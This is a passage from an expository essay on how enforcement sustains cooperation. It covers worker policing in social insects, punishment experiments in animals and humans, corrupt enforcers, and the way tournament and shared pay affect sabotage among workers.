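where each r is her relatedness to that kind of offspring. In a large colony without policing, nearly all the males are workers' sons. If a worker's relatedness to her own son is set at 1, her relatedness to a sister and to a sister's son both equal the relatedness among workers, r. The two sides then balance when the share of workers that lay is

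e/(e + w) = (1 − r)/(1 + r)

If relatedness alone held workers back, 14% would lay eggs if the queen mated once (r = 0.75), 33% if she mated twice (r = 0.5) and 54% if she mated ten times (r = 0.3), as honeybee queens roughly do. Relatedness alone would still keep almost half of honeybee workers from laying, but at least 99.9% actually refrain.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this explanation in 2006 on nine species of wasp and the honeybee. A smaller proportion of workers laid eggs in species where nestmates policed more effectively by killing workers' eggs. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid in the species whose workers were more closely related, but this reversed in colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops. Kin selection predicts this second result. The effect of relatedness had been hidden by policing, which is strongest where workers are least related.

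About 40% of workers lay eggs in queenless honeybee colonies, compared with 0.01% to 0.1% when there is a queen. Ratnieks and Wenseleers regard 40% as close to the predicted 54%. However, a queenless colony rears only a last batch of males before it dies out, so workers have no more sisters to work for. Frank's first model then applies, in which the equilibrium is 1 − r, or 70%. The honeybee data therefore support the direction of the theory better than the exact figure. Ten species are also a small sample, and nine of them belong to one family of wasps.

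A second test concerns larvae that could become either queens or workers. In most bees that found colonies by swarming, adults determine which larvae become queens by giving a few of them large cells and more food. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, queens and workers are the same size and grow in identical sealed cells, so adults can't control which a larva becomes. If larvae develop according to their own interests, the theory predicts that 20% will become queens, and up to 20% do. The colony needs only one or two a year, and workers kill the rest. In honeybees the same theory predicts 56%, but adults control the food and only about 0.01% become queens.

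### Enforcement from genomes to societies

Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) argue in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* that something similar holds at every level of life. They contrast alliances among relatives, such as insect colonies and the cells of a body, with alliances among unrelated partners, such as the genes of a genome or a plant and its pollinators. Kin selection can't explain restraint between unrelated partners, but enforcement occurs in both kinds.

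They count an action as enforcement only if it evolved at least partly because it curbs selfishness among cooperating partners. It may do so by changing how much an individual deals with each partner, or by changing how the partners behave. If β is the weight of each partner in an individual's life and z is that partner's selfishness, the selfishness the individual experiences is

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ

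Suppose an individual deals equally with ten partners, one completely selfish (z = 1) and the others not selfish at all. Then y is 0.1. The individual can halve y either by dealing half as much with the selfish partner and more with the others, or by cutting that partner's selfishness to 0.5. A bee that abandons a plant with too little nectar does the first, and workers that hold down an ant trying to overthrow the breeding female do the second.

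Ågren and colleagues modelled several systems separately, including early replicating molecules, simple cells that fuse, and mutualisms between species. Without enforcement, selfish traits spread and damaged the whole. When enforcement could evolve, it did so over a wide range of conditions in every model, although high costs made it less likely or less effective. The logic is the same as in Frank's model of policing. In the model of early replicators, molecules that share a cell also share an interest in its survival. This interest is too weak to produce much cooperation directly, but it is strong enough to favour a mechanism that restrains the others, and cooperation then evolves under that mechanism.

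Enforcement doesn't replace kin selection as an explanation, since these models also rely on benefits to the enforcer or its relatives. Ågren and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the two are alternatives only in that most kin selection explanations leave enforcement out. The models are also limited evidence for how common enforcement is, because real species may not meet a model's conditions even if its result holds across a wide range of them. Ågren and colleagues also chose systems in which enforcement was already known or suspected.

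Their strongest evidence comes from cases where enforcement fails. In the 1970s, biologists noticed that some crosses between fruit flies produced abnormal offspring. The cause was the P element, a piece of DNA that copies itself around the genome and harms flies that can't silence it. American populations evolved silencing in less than 40 years. *Wolbachia* bacteria, which live inside insect cells and pass from mother to offspring, can kill so many male eggs in one butterfly species that only a few percent of the adults are male. A gene that protects the males can spread within a few generations. In both cases, the harm was real and genomes could suppress it.

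### Does kinship have to come first?

The biologist Jacobus Boomsma has argued since 2007 that this emphasis puts the history of insect societies in the wrong order. He thinks permanent worker castes evolved only where a queen mated with one male for life. Her daughters are then related to their sisters by 0.75 and their brothers by 0.25, an average of 0.5, which is also their relatedness to their own offspring. Raising siblings is therefore as valuable to a daughter as raising offspring, so selection favours staying to help if it is even slightly more efficient. If the queen mates with two males, the average falls to 0.375, and a daughter must be able to raise a third more siblings than offspring for selection to favour helping.

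William Hughes and colleagues supported this in 2008 with a study of the family trees of 267 species of ants, bees and wasps. In all eight lineages where sociality had evolved independently, the ancestral queens mated with a single male. Queens that mate many times, like the honeybee's, appeared later, after workers had lost the ability to mate and could no longer easily leave to breed on their own. On this view, policing evolved late and reduced conflict in societies that kinship and lifetime commitment had already created.

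Ratnieks, a co-author of Hughes, largely accepts that sociality came before coercion. He and Wenseleers found little evidence that coercion started insect societies. Parents could in theory have underfed some of their young so that helping became the young's best option, but the sizes of female paper wasps don't suggest this happened. Species with simple societies do have coercive behaviours, but these societies are tens of millions of years old, so the coercion probably evolved after sociality did. Ratnieks and Wenseleers add that if coercion had been enough to start them, insect societies should be more common than they are.

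Ågren and colleagues also accept that distinct worker castes seem to have evolved only in monogamous species, so the disagreement is mainly about whether to credit kinship or enforcement for the cooperation. For insects, kinship explains why workers exist, and enforcement explains why so few honeybee workers lay now. Boomsma's objection applies less well to unrelated partners, because kinship can't have come before enforcement there. The bobtail squid takes in light-producing bacteria from the sea in every generation, so the partnership isn't inherited, yet the squid's defences exclude nearly all the bacteria that don't produce light.

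### How often do animals cheat?

Enforcement can only be central to animal societies if some members would otherwise do better by cheating. In *Cheating and punishment in cooperative animal societies*, Riehl and Frederickson (2016) point out that an animal cheats in this sense only if it has higher fitness than the cooperators and its behaviour lowers theirs, so doing less work is not enough. They conclude that cheating and punishment are both probably rarer than biologists often suppose, and that uncooperative individuals typically have lower fitness than cooperative ones. A review of cooperation between species also found cheating to be rare, though Washington State University reported that the reviewers found little information to go on.

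Cooperation that directly benefits the cooperator needs neither kinship nor enforcement. In an earlier review of 213 bird species that raise young in groups, Riehl found that 55% nest in nuclear families and that many of the others include unrelated helpers. These helpers may gain a safer territory or a chance to inherit the territory.

But enforcement can matter even when punishment is rare. Cant (2010), in *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, observes that people respond to threats of punishment that rarely have to be carried out, and that some animals may do the same. Cheating would be rare if enforcement were effective, but also if the animals had no reason to cheat. To tell the two apart, researchers have to make an animal cheat and see what happens.

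Some animals punish group members that do not help. When experimenters prevented superb fairy-wren helpers from helping, the breeding males punished them. In the cichlid fish *Neolamprologus pulcher*, dominant breeders let helpers stay on their territory in exchange for work. *Punishment controls helper defence against egg predators but not fish predators* (Naef and Taborsky, 2020) reports that breeders became more aggressive towards helpers that the experimenters had kept from defending the eggs. Breeders did not do this when helpers failed to defend against predators of fish, perhaps because helpers have their own reasons to drive those away. House mice that nurse their young together did not punish partners that nursed less, according to *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice*.

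Enforcement thus differs between species and even between tasks within one species. It also depends on kinship. In *Nepotism mediates enforced cooperation in asymmetric negotiations*, García-Ruiz and Taborsky (2024) found that the cichlids' dominant breeders demand less work from related helpers.

### When a stranger joins the group

Self-restraint is very stable against mutants that arise within a group of close relatives. If r = 0.9, members compete at z = 0.1 and have a fitness of 0.9. A mutant that competes at z = 0.5 is mostly surrounded by relatives that carry the same mutation, so its group's average z is 0.46. Its fitness is only about 0.59, and selection removes it quickly. Under complete policing in Frank's 1995 model, by contrast, such a mutant is neither better nor worse off.

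An unrelated newcomer poses a different threat. Suppose one joins nine of these relatives and competes five times as hard as they do, at 0.5. The group average is now 0.14, so the newcomer has a fitness of about 3.1 while that of its neighbours falls to 0.61, and it leaves five times as many copies as each of them.

Now suppose the nine have r = 0.4 and police fully at a cost of 0.2, and the newcomer again competes five times as hard as they do but does no policing. Its fitness is about 0.93, and the nine have about 0.57 each. The newcomer still gains, partly by avoiding the cost of policing, but it leaves only 1.6 times as many copies as each neighbour. Self-restraint depends on who the other members are, whereas policing restrains any member it can reach. Relying on self-restraint alone is therefore riskier for a group that often takes in strangers.

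### When enforcement stops

Members of a policed group may remain highly competitive, so a sudden end to policing can be much worse for them than never having had it. Relatedness, rather than enforcement, supports self-restraint, and it usually takes generations to change.

When a honeybee colony loses its queen, cooperation declines but does not collapse. Work continues, but less efficiently, because the workers that lay eggs waste time fighting and produce more eggs than the colony can rear. Most workers still don't lay, so some of their altruism was voluntary rather than enforced.

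Cleaner fish respond to a lapse in enforcement within minutes. These fish eat parasites off larger fish, often in male and female pairs, and the male may chase a female that bites the client instead. *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* reports tests of 12 pairs, which measured a female's restraint by how many pieces of a less preferred food she ate before cheating. Females ate 4.5 pieces on average when the male could see them and 3.6 when he couldn't. The difference is modest beside the variation among the fish, but statistically significant (P = 0.004). It also bears on a dispute, described in *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*, over whether animal "punishment" changes behaviour in the long run or only while it lasts, because these females had not simply learned to stop cheating.

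Cooperation among people also often depends on enforcement. In an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, strangers played in groups of four, and each player received 20 units of money. Every unit a player put into a common pool paid 0.4 units to each of the four, so contributing raised the group's total earnings but lowered the contributor's own. In some rounds, players could also spend money to reduce the earnings of others. Roughly three quarters of players contributed at least 15 units by the last of six rounds with punishment, while roughly three quarters contributed 5 or fewer by the last of six rounds without it. When the experimenters removed punishment from groups that had started with it, contributions dropped immediately.

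Those results suggest that enforcement increased cooperation and that removing it undid the gain. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a more troubling result in 2000, from a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels, a few dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Late collections at these centres rose over the following weeks until they were about twice as common as before, while the other four centres saw no such change. The six centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week, but late collections stayed at the higher level until the study ended a few weeks later.

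Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have been considerate towards the teachers until the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy, and when the fine was removed, they may have seen it as a free service. Or parents may not have known how the centres would react to lateness, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Only the first explanation means that enforcement destroyed goodwill. The second could happen among purely selfish people, and the data are consistent with both. The study also tested only one small fine in one city. Tim Kurz and colleagues later found in laboratory experiments that fines deter better when they are presented as punishment rather than compensation and are collected in public.

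Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach examined goodwill more directly in 2003. An investor could send money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee chose how much to return. The investor also stated how much they wanted back, and some investors could threaten a fine of 4 units if the trustee returned less than requested. Trustees returned about 41% of the tripled sum when no fine was possible, about 30% when the investor threatened one, and about 48% when the investor could have threatened one but chose not to. Fehr and John List found a similar pattern among chief executives in Costa Rica.

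Fehr and Rockenbach thought that trustees were responding to what the threat revealed about the investor, since threats that backed greedy demands reduced cooperation the most. Daniel Houser and colleagues tested this in 2008 by letting chance impose the threat in some games. Trustees behaved the same whether the threat came from chance or from the investor. Without a threat, they typically returned something, but less than the investor asked for. When threatened, most returned the full amount if the request was small compared with the fine, and nothing if it was large. The threat seems to have led trustees to calculate what paid best. This implies that a weak fine can be worse than none, while a strong fine can work as long as it stays in force.

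Laetitia Mulder and colleagues found that people in groups whose sanction had been removed trusted one another less and cooperated less than people in groups that had never had one. But Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand found that people who had played games where cooperation was in their interest, because they were likely to meet the same partners again, were afterwards more generous to strangers in games where it wasn't. Enforcement may therefore leave behind a habit of cooperating as well as a loss of goodwill. Its lasting effect seems to depend on how people interpreted it and on how much they restrained themselves voluntarily before it began.

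A fine can weaken a person's own reason for being considerate within weeks. The evolutionary models include no such effect. In them, policing lowers the benefit of selfishness but doesn't change relatedness, so a worker has the same interest in her sisters' offspring with or without it.

### Ways round enforcement

Enforcement also creates selection for evading it. Some stingless bees, for example, evade it by developing into dwarf queens in workers' cells. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay their eggs in unrelated queenless colonies, where policing has stopped. Bumblebee queens eat their workers' eggs, and the workers sometimes kill the queen.

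In the most damaging case, some workers of the Cape honeybee of South Africa enter colonies of another subspecies and lay eggs that its workers don't remove, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. According to Ågren and colleagues, these lineages can make colonies collapse and devastate beekeepers' stocks. Honeybee policing removes nearly all the eggs of ordinary workers, but it depends on telling them apart from a queen's eggs, so it fails when a worker's eggs resemble a queen's closely enough.

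Voluntary restraint involves no enforcement to evade, so a worker that refrains from laying eggs because her relatives benefit would gain nothing by disguising her eggs. But self-restraint also gives a group no defence against intruders. A policing group can evolve better defences, as the fruit flies did against the P element. Enforcement lasts if such countermeasures appear faster than new ways to evade them.

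Engineers who want to spread useful genes through wild mosquitoes are on the cheating side of this race. They build genes that get into more than their fair share of offspring, and one of their main concerns is how easily other genes evolve to suppress them. Ågren and colleagues report that the best prospects are genes that suppressors can't easily target, or that harm the insect less than suppressing them would. Selection favours better enforcement only against evasion that does enough harm, so cheats that do very little harm may persist in a policed group.

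## Why would enforcers enforce, and who checks them?

Enforcement lasts only if somebody keeps giving up resources to do it. Fehr and Gächter's game, in which each unit put into the common pool returns 0.4 units to each of the four players, shows why that is difficult. Suppose three players put in all 20 of their units and the fourth puts in nothing. If one contributor spent 10 units on a punishment that made the fourth player put in all 20 units in the next round, all four would receive 8 more units in that round. The punisher would end up 2 units worse off, while the other two contributors would each gain 8.

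Each contributor would therefore rather leave the punishing to someone else. Benefiting from enforcement while others bear its cost is called second-order free riding, and people who do it may otherwise cooperate fully. The punishers could punish them too, but that also has a cost, which players would again prefer to leave to others. The science writer Philip Ball describes this as an infinite regress in *Who should pay for the police?* (2010).

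The problem shrinks when the same people will meet many times. If the fourth player contributes for five more rounds, the punisher gets back 40 units for the 10 spent. *When Punishment Pays* argues that punishing is in the punisher's own interest under a wide range of conditions typical of economic experiments. The other contributors still each gain 40 units without spending anything, so each may wait for somebody else to punish. But they don't all have to punish every time. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calculates that if each member of a group of 25 has only a 10% chance of punishing a free rider, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of them will. In its simulations, that was enough to keep cooperation near 95%.

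### Expelling selfish members

In Frank's 1995 model, policing raises the group's output immediately. Often, however, a selfish member has already done the damage, and any benefit from punishing that member comes later. Frank modelled this case in 2003 by letting cooperative members expel selfish ones.

Members interact in two periods. Each acts selfishly with probability *z* and otherwise cooperates, behaving the same way in both periods. Everyone's payoff is proportional to the group's level of cooperation, 1 − Z, but cooperators lose a fraction *d* of theirs. This *d* is different from the earlier *d*, which stood for the loss from competitiveness.

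Cooperators can also invest an amount *a* in policing. This takes a fraction caZ of their first-period payoff, because more selfish members means more work for the police. The cooperators expel each selfish member with probability E = (1 − Z)A, and expelled members get nothing in the second period. Those who remain get a payoff proportional to F = 1 − (1 − E)Z. If *K* is the weight of the second period relative to the first, fitness is

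w = z[(1 − Z) + K(1 − E)F] + (1 − z)(1 − d)[(1 − Z)(1 − caZ) + KF]

Without policing, selfishness settles at z* = 1 − r/[d(1 + r)], provided this is positive. Policing then spreads from zero if

c < K(d − r)/(1 − d)

With d = 0.5, r = 0.2 and K = 1, members act selfishly two thirds of the time before policing, and policing spreads if c is below 0.6. A relatedness of 0.2 corresponds to a group of five unrelated members. If c is 0.5 and one of the five starts policing at a = 0.3, it gives up a tenth of its first-period payoff whenever it cooperates, and the chance that a selfish member is gone by the second period rises from zero to 2%. The policing member's fitness rises from 0.5556 to 0.5565. Its four neighbours, who are second-order free riders, rise to 0.5620, a gain about seven times as large. Policing still spreads because the policing member does better than the members of all the other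 groups, where nobody polices.

The benefit of enforcement comes in the second period, so halving K halves the highest cost at which policing can start. A higher d makes policing easier to start because it leaves more selfish members to expel. Higher relatedness makes it harder, and when r exceeds d, policing can't spread even at zero cost. Selfishness is then already rare, and an expelled member loses its whole second period. That member may well carry the policing trait itself, since every member sometimes acts selfishly.

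This model has the same weakness as Frank's earlier one, because policing takes a percentage of a payoff that selfishness has already reduced. If policing instead subtracted a fixed amount from the cooperator's first-period payoff, the limit on c would drop from 0.6 to 0.2 for the group of five, and from 0.98 to about 0.02 for a hundred unrelated members.

### Other ways to make enforcement pay

Competition between groups can support enforcers who never make up their losses within their own group. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, argue that punishers' disadvantage shrinks as cheating becomes rare, while cooperators' disadvantage stays the same. Suppose that in a group of 20, each cooperator gives up 10 units and each punisher gives up 1 more for every cheat. Cooperators always end up 10 units behind cheats who escape punishment. Punishers end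 up 10 units behind cooperators who don't punish when half the group cheats, but only 1 unit behind when there is a single cheat. Once punishers are common, cheating is rare, and a slight advantage for groups with more punishers is enough to keep punishers common.

An experiment by Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, fits this account. People punished cheats more readily when their group was competing with another, but were no more likely to punish cooperators. The cost of punishing matters too. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, successive generations of players played a similar game in groups of ten. Contributions stayed high when punishing cost 1 cent, but fell to a low level after nine generations when it cost 5 cents. At 2 cents, they fell at first and recovered after three or four generations.

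Group competition explains how punishment persists better than it explains how punishment starts, because a lone punisher in a group full of cheats loses a great deal. Boyd et al. (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, remove much of this loss by assuming that people punish only when enough others will join in. In groups of 18, those willing to punish begin by signaling this, at some loss to themselves. If enough of them signal, they cooperate and punish anyone who doesn't. Otherwise they do nothing further and lose only what they gave up to signal.

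Punishing together also reduces the punishers' losses. In the model's standard case, four punishers each lose a sixteenth of what one would lose alone, so their total loss falls to a quarter. If the rule requires four punishers and the group has exactly four, none of them can free ride on the others, because cooperation would never start if one dropped out. When cooperation brings the group four times what its members put in, a punisher who dropped out would lose, by a rough calculation from the model's values, about fifty times what a member puts into a single act of cooperation.

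A fifth punisher in such a group adds little and would do better to leave the punishing to the other four, so the population settles into a mixture of punishers and non-punishers. Second-order free riders, who cooperate but never punish, can enter this mixture, but they replace the other non-punishers, and the proportion of punishers barely changes.

Rare punishers can't spread in this model when groups form at random, unless a lone punisher gains at least as much as it loses. If relatedness between different members is 0.07, an estimate for human foragers, rare punishers who need up to three partners can spread when cooperation yields four times what the cooperator gives up, but not when it yields only twice that amount. (By the definition used so far, which includes the member itself, r is about 0.12.) Members must also lose enough by signaling that those who would never punish don't gain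 by bluffing.

In 2004 the biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West argued that punishment depends mostly on whether punishers themselves receive more cooperation. Suppose an individual loses 2 units by punishing, and others respond by giving it 5 units more help than they give a non-punisher. It gains 3 units overall, and none of the extra help goes to anyone else. This could happen if individuals cooperate more with partners who are likely to punish them. The cleaner fish described earlier seem to do this, because a female holds back more when the male can see her, and he feeds on the client that she doesn't drive away. Gardner and West also found that relatedness directly works against punishment, since a punisher's target may be a relative.

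People can also pay for enforcement in advance, as taxpayers do when they fund a police force. Ball describes a model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues in which players first decide whether to contribute to a fund for punishing cheats. If nobody cheats, the contributions are wasted. But even then the fund exposes second-order free riders, because anyone can see who hasn't paid. The fund displaces punishment by individuals if it punishes these free riders as well as cheats; otherwise, individual punishers do better.

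In Frank's 1996 model, the strong do most of the policing because it takes a smaller proportion of their resources. How far policing shifts to them depends on its cost. A 7.5% advantage in resources adds 0.75 to a member's policing level when the cost parameter c is 0.1, but only 0.15 when c is 0.5. Frank added in 2003 that strong members can also control weak ones more easily, and that they gain more from a productive group if they do most of its reproducing. He expects the same shift toward strong members in the ostracism model, though he didn't work it out. However, the 1996 model leaves out the possibility that strong members use their control over others to avoid being policed.

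### Enforcers who cheat

Some enforcers do what they stop others from doing. In the tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, the queen and egg-laying workers seem to do most of the policing of egg-laying by other workers. A worker that eats a rival's egg makes room for her own, so she gains even if the colony doesn't.

Eldakar, Farrell and Wilson (2007), in *Selfish Punishment*, found in a simulation that altruism and punishment become negatively correlated, so punishers tend to be cheats. An altruist who punishes bears the burden of both helping and punishing, and falls behind altruists who only help. A cheat who punishes avoids the burden of helping, and every rival it deters leaves it more altruists to exploit.

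Eldakar and Wilson (2008), in *Selfishness as second-order altruism*, showed that punishers who cheat can coexist stably with altruists, because they stop cheating from taking over by punishing other cheats. Eldakar and Wilson describe this as a division of labour in which the gains from cheating help to make up for what the punishers lose by enforcing. According to Binghamton University, they got the idea from a study in which the people most likely to cheat were also the most likely to punish other cheats. The altruists are protected from a larger number of cheats but have to tolerate the ones who protect them.

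Whether enforcing is worthwhile depends on how the enforcers treat one another. *Power and Corruption* (Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán, 2011) models a population in which cheats who punish others are punished less than ordinary cheats. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) studies the same game with these payoffs. Two cooperators who meet get 2 each, and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 4 and the cooperator loses 1. Punishing someone reduces the punisher's payoff by 0.2.

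Corrupt punishers, who cheat and also punish other cheats, can last only if their own punishment is milder than an ordinary cheat's by more than 0.2. Otherwise ordinary cheats do better, because they avoid the losses that come from punishing others. If corrupt punishers last, everyone else cooperates but never punishes, and the two types settle at the proportion where both do equally well. The table shows the outcome for different punishments between corrupt punishers.

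| Punishment a corrupt punisher receives | Share of corrupt punishers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | −0.7 |
| 1.3 | 80% | −0.4 |
| 1.8 | 67% | 0 |
| 2.8 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 4.8 | 33% | 1.0 |

If nobody polices, everyone cheats and the average payoff is 0. Corrupt policing does better only when corrupt punishers punish one another by more than 1.8. They then make up less than two thirds of the population, which leaves enough cooperators to offset the losses from cheating. In general, the punishment plus the punisher's loss from inflicting it must exceed the exploited cooperator's loss times the cheat's gain, divided by the reward for mutual cooperation. Here that threshold is 1 × 4/2 = 2. Below it, the group would be better off with no policing, because the enforcers take as much as ordinary cheats would and also waste resources fighting each other.

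Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán suggested that economic policy might use corruption to a society's advantage, and that enforcers should always face milder punishment than others. The model gives this advice only limited support. Enforcers do need some privilege for corruption to last, but the group does best when the punishment for corrupt enforcers is severe in absolute terms. Even in the best row of the table, the payoff is only half of the 2 that everyone would get if all cooperated. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin add that more corrupt countries tend to have more crime and less trust, the opposite of what one would expect if corruption sustained cooperation, but such correlations can't show which causes which.

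An enforcer who takes bribes exempts others from the rules as well as itself. Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* describes an experiment in which a leader could punish the members of a group or accept bribes from them. Allowing bribes reduced contributions to the common good by 25%, and leaders with more power to punish were about twice as likely to accept bribes. One possible reason is that a free rider facing a fine of 10 gains by paying any bribe below 10, so an enforcer who can impose larger fines can collect larger bribes.

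### Who checks the enforcers?

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz tried to explain why firms have bosses. When people produce something together, such as two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck, it is hard to see how much each contributed, so each has a reason to slack. A specialist can monitor them, but this enforcer may slack too. Alchian and Demsetz's solution was to pay the workers agreed amounts, let the monitor keep the rest, and give the monitor the right to hire and dismiss workers.

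Suppose five workers each earn 20 and together produce 130, and the monitor keeps the remaining 30. If one worker slacks and output drops by 15, the monitor loses all 15, so the monitor gains from any check that prevents the loss and costs less than 15. If all six shared output equally, the monitor would lose only 2.5 and would ignore most slacking. The monitor who keeps the remainder recovers everything a check saves, while Frank's police recover only a fraction r of what they save for the group, and r is almost zero in a large group of strangers.

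The same arrangement gives the monitor a reason to cheat the workers. Falsely accusing a worker of slacking and withholding the wage would raise the monitor's income by 20, more than catching a real slacker would. This risk is smaller when workers can easily leave for another employer, because a monitor known for withholding wages would then have to pay more to attract anyone. The arrangement also needs an output that someone can own, so it suits a firm better than a police force or a court, where a judge who kept the fines would have a strong reason to convict innocent people.

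The economist Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize for founding mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. His prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), takes its title from the Roman poet Juvenal, who suggested that setting guards over wives was pointless because the guards couldn't be trusted either. Plato had been more optimistic, and in *The Republic* he considered it absurd that the guardians of a city should need guarding.

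Hurwicz avoided choosing between trusting enforcers and suspecting them by treating them as players in the game. He told Twin Cities Business that economics has one game in which people make only legal moves and a "true game" in which some of their moves are illegal. Anyone who writes the rules should expect players to cheat. In the true game, enforcers can take bribes or skip inspections, so enforcement works only if enforcing honestly is also their best move. The remedy proposed by Alchian and Demsetz meets this condition when a monitor is tempted to be lazy, but not when a monitor is tempted to be dishonest.

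A second layer of enforcers would need watching too, unless enforcers at some level also check one another. Honeybee workers do this without a hierarchy. Each worker can destroy eggs that other workers lay, and they can destroy hers, so they need no outside enforcer. *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* reaches a related conclusion by modeling bribery in human societies. In the model, central punishment stops working when people can bribe the authority, and a weaker authority does better because it leaves room for ordinary members to punish one another.

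Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin tested whether enforcers could keep one another honest in the corruption game. They added a transfer of 0.01 from each non-punisher to any punisher it meets, which might represent a gain in status or a small tax. Punishing someone lowers the punisher's payoff by 20 times as much. Honest punishers lose nothing when there is nobody to punish, so the transfer then puts them ahead of second-order free riders. Based on the game's payoffs, this advantage disappears when more than about 5% of encounters are with cheats.

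Cheating a cooperator brings an extra payoff of 2. If the punishment exceeds 2 for both ordinary cheats and corrupt punishers, a population made up only of honest punishers is stable, and everyone gets a payoff of 2. With a punishment of 4 for ordinary cheats and 2.8 for corrupt punishers, the same population could settle at an average payoff of 0, about 0.5 or 2, depending on where it starts. In simulations that began with nearly everyone corrupt, up to 80% of runs ended with honest punishers in charge. That share was highest when punishments were harsh and about the same for corrupt punishers as for everyone else.

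The result depends on punishers gaining from their dealings with the people they protect. If they lose even slightly, for instance because others resent them, honest enforcement is unstable, and the population ends up with either corrupt police or none.

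## How do competitive pay and shared pay change the way workers treat each other?

An employer decides what workers' pay depends on, so it can remove their reason to harm one another instead of relying only on catching and punishing them. Tournament pay rewards a worker for ranking above colleagues, as when a company promotes the best of several managers, so one worker's loss is another's gain. Team pay rewards workers for what they produce together. When they split their joint earnings equally, their prospects are equal because no one can enlarge their own share at a colleague's expense.

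### Paying workers for their rank

The standard theory of tournament pay comes from two economists. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, consider two equally able workers whose output depends on effort, *e*, and luck. The employer pays a prize W₁ to whoever produces more and a smaller prize W₂ to the other. Each worker increases their effort until

C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g

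C′(e) is the cost to the worker of one more unit of effort, and *g* is how much one more unit of output raises the chance of winning when the two workers are level. If *g* is 0.25 and the prizes differ by 4, an extra unit of effort raises the worker's expected prize by 0.25 × 4 = 1. A piece rate of 1 (a fixed payment for each unit produced) would give the same reward, so both schemes lead to the same effort.

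Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. Widening the gap eventually stops being profitable for an employer, because workers would put in more effort than their output is worth, and a rival firm could hire them away by offering a smaller gap.

Since the two workers put in equal effort, each has an even chance of winning, and luck decides the outcome. The tournament still gives each worker a reason to work hard, because more effort would raise their chance of winning. Lazear and Rosen used this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though their skills don't triple that day. On their account, the president's salary is a prize that makes everyone below work harder.

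Employers may prefer tournaments because it is often easier to judge who did better than to measure what each person produced. Comparing workers also cancels out anything that affects them all equally, such as a harsh supervisor or a bad year for the firm, which may appeal to workers who dislike risk.

In the 1981 model, workers can get ahead only by working harder, but a worker also rises in the ranking when a rival does worse. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) examined personnel managers' claim that more equal pay reduces disharmony. He found that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, a smaller pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm, so some levelling of pay is efficient. He thought the managers' claim was far from obvious in general, since better workers may resent equal pay.

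### What sabotage does to the comparison

Suppose two workers produce output worth 1 a unit. Effort *e* costs a worker *e*²/2. Each can also sabotage the other, which lowers the other's output by *s* and costs the saboteur *ks*²/2. The higher *k* is, the harder sabotage is compared with work. The surplus is the value of the output minus the costs of effort and sabotage.

Suppose each extra unit of lead in a tournament is worth 1 to a worker. Effort e and sabotage s widen the lead equally, so another unit of either brings a reward of 1. The worker increases each until the cost of another unit equals that reward. That cost is e for effort and ks for sabotage, so e = 1 and s = 1/k.

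If the two workers share everything equally, each gets only half of what another unit of their own effort produces, so e = 0.5. A worker who sabotages the other loses half of what the sabotage destroys, so s = 0.

The table shows the results per worker when k is 4. It also includes a piece rate of 1 and a tournament with a smaller prize gap.

| Pay scheme | Effort | Sabotage | Output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
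| Piece rate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tournament, reward of 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Tournament, reward of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Equal sharing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

An employer who looked only at output would choose the tournament with a reward of 1 over equal sharing. But the workers spend 0.5 on effort and 0.125 on sabotage to produce 0.75, leaving a surplus of 0.125, a third of what sharing gives. In general the tournament's surplus is 1/2 − 3/(2k), which exceeds the 0.375 from sharing only when k is above 12.

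It helps to narrow the gap between the prizes, as Lazear suggested. At k = 4 the best reward is 0.6, which almost doubles the surplus, although the workers produce less than they would by sharing. Even if the employer chooses the best gap for every k, the tournament does better than sharing only when k is above about 10.6.

Piece rates do best because a worker's pay doesn't depend on colleagues' output, so workers are fully rewarded for effort and gain nothing from sabotage. An employer who can measure each worker's output can therefore remove the conflict without making workers share pay. The choice between tournaments and teams matters most where individual output is hard to measure.

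Pay schemes also differ in whether they reward helping a colleague. Suppose each of two workers can raise the other's output by *h* at a cost of kh²/2. In a tournament, helping reduces the helper's own lead, and under a piece rate it earns the helper nothing. Under equal sharing, the helper receives half of the extra output, and so helps until kh = 0.5. At k = 4, this raises the surplus per worker from 0.375 to about 0.47. If help is easier, with k below 3, equal sharing gives a larger surplus than the piece rate.

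Sharing loses its advantage as the group grows. If ten workers share equally, each keeps a tenth of what their extra effort produces, so e = 0.1 and the surplus is 0.095 each, ignoring help. If their employer instead paired them off in five tournaments, the surplus would still be 0.125 each at k = 4.

### The problem of teams

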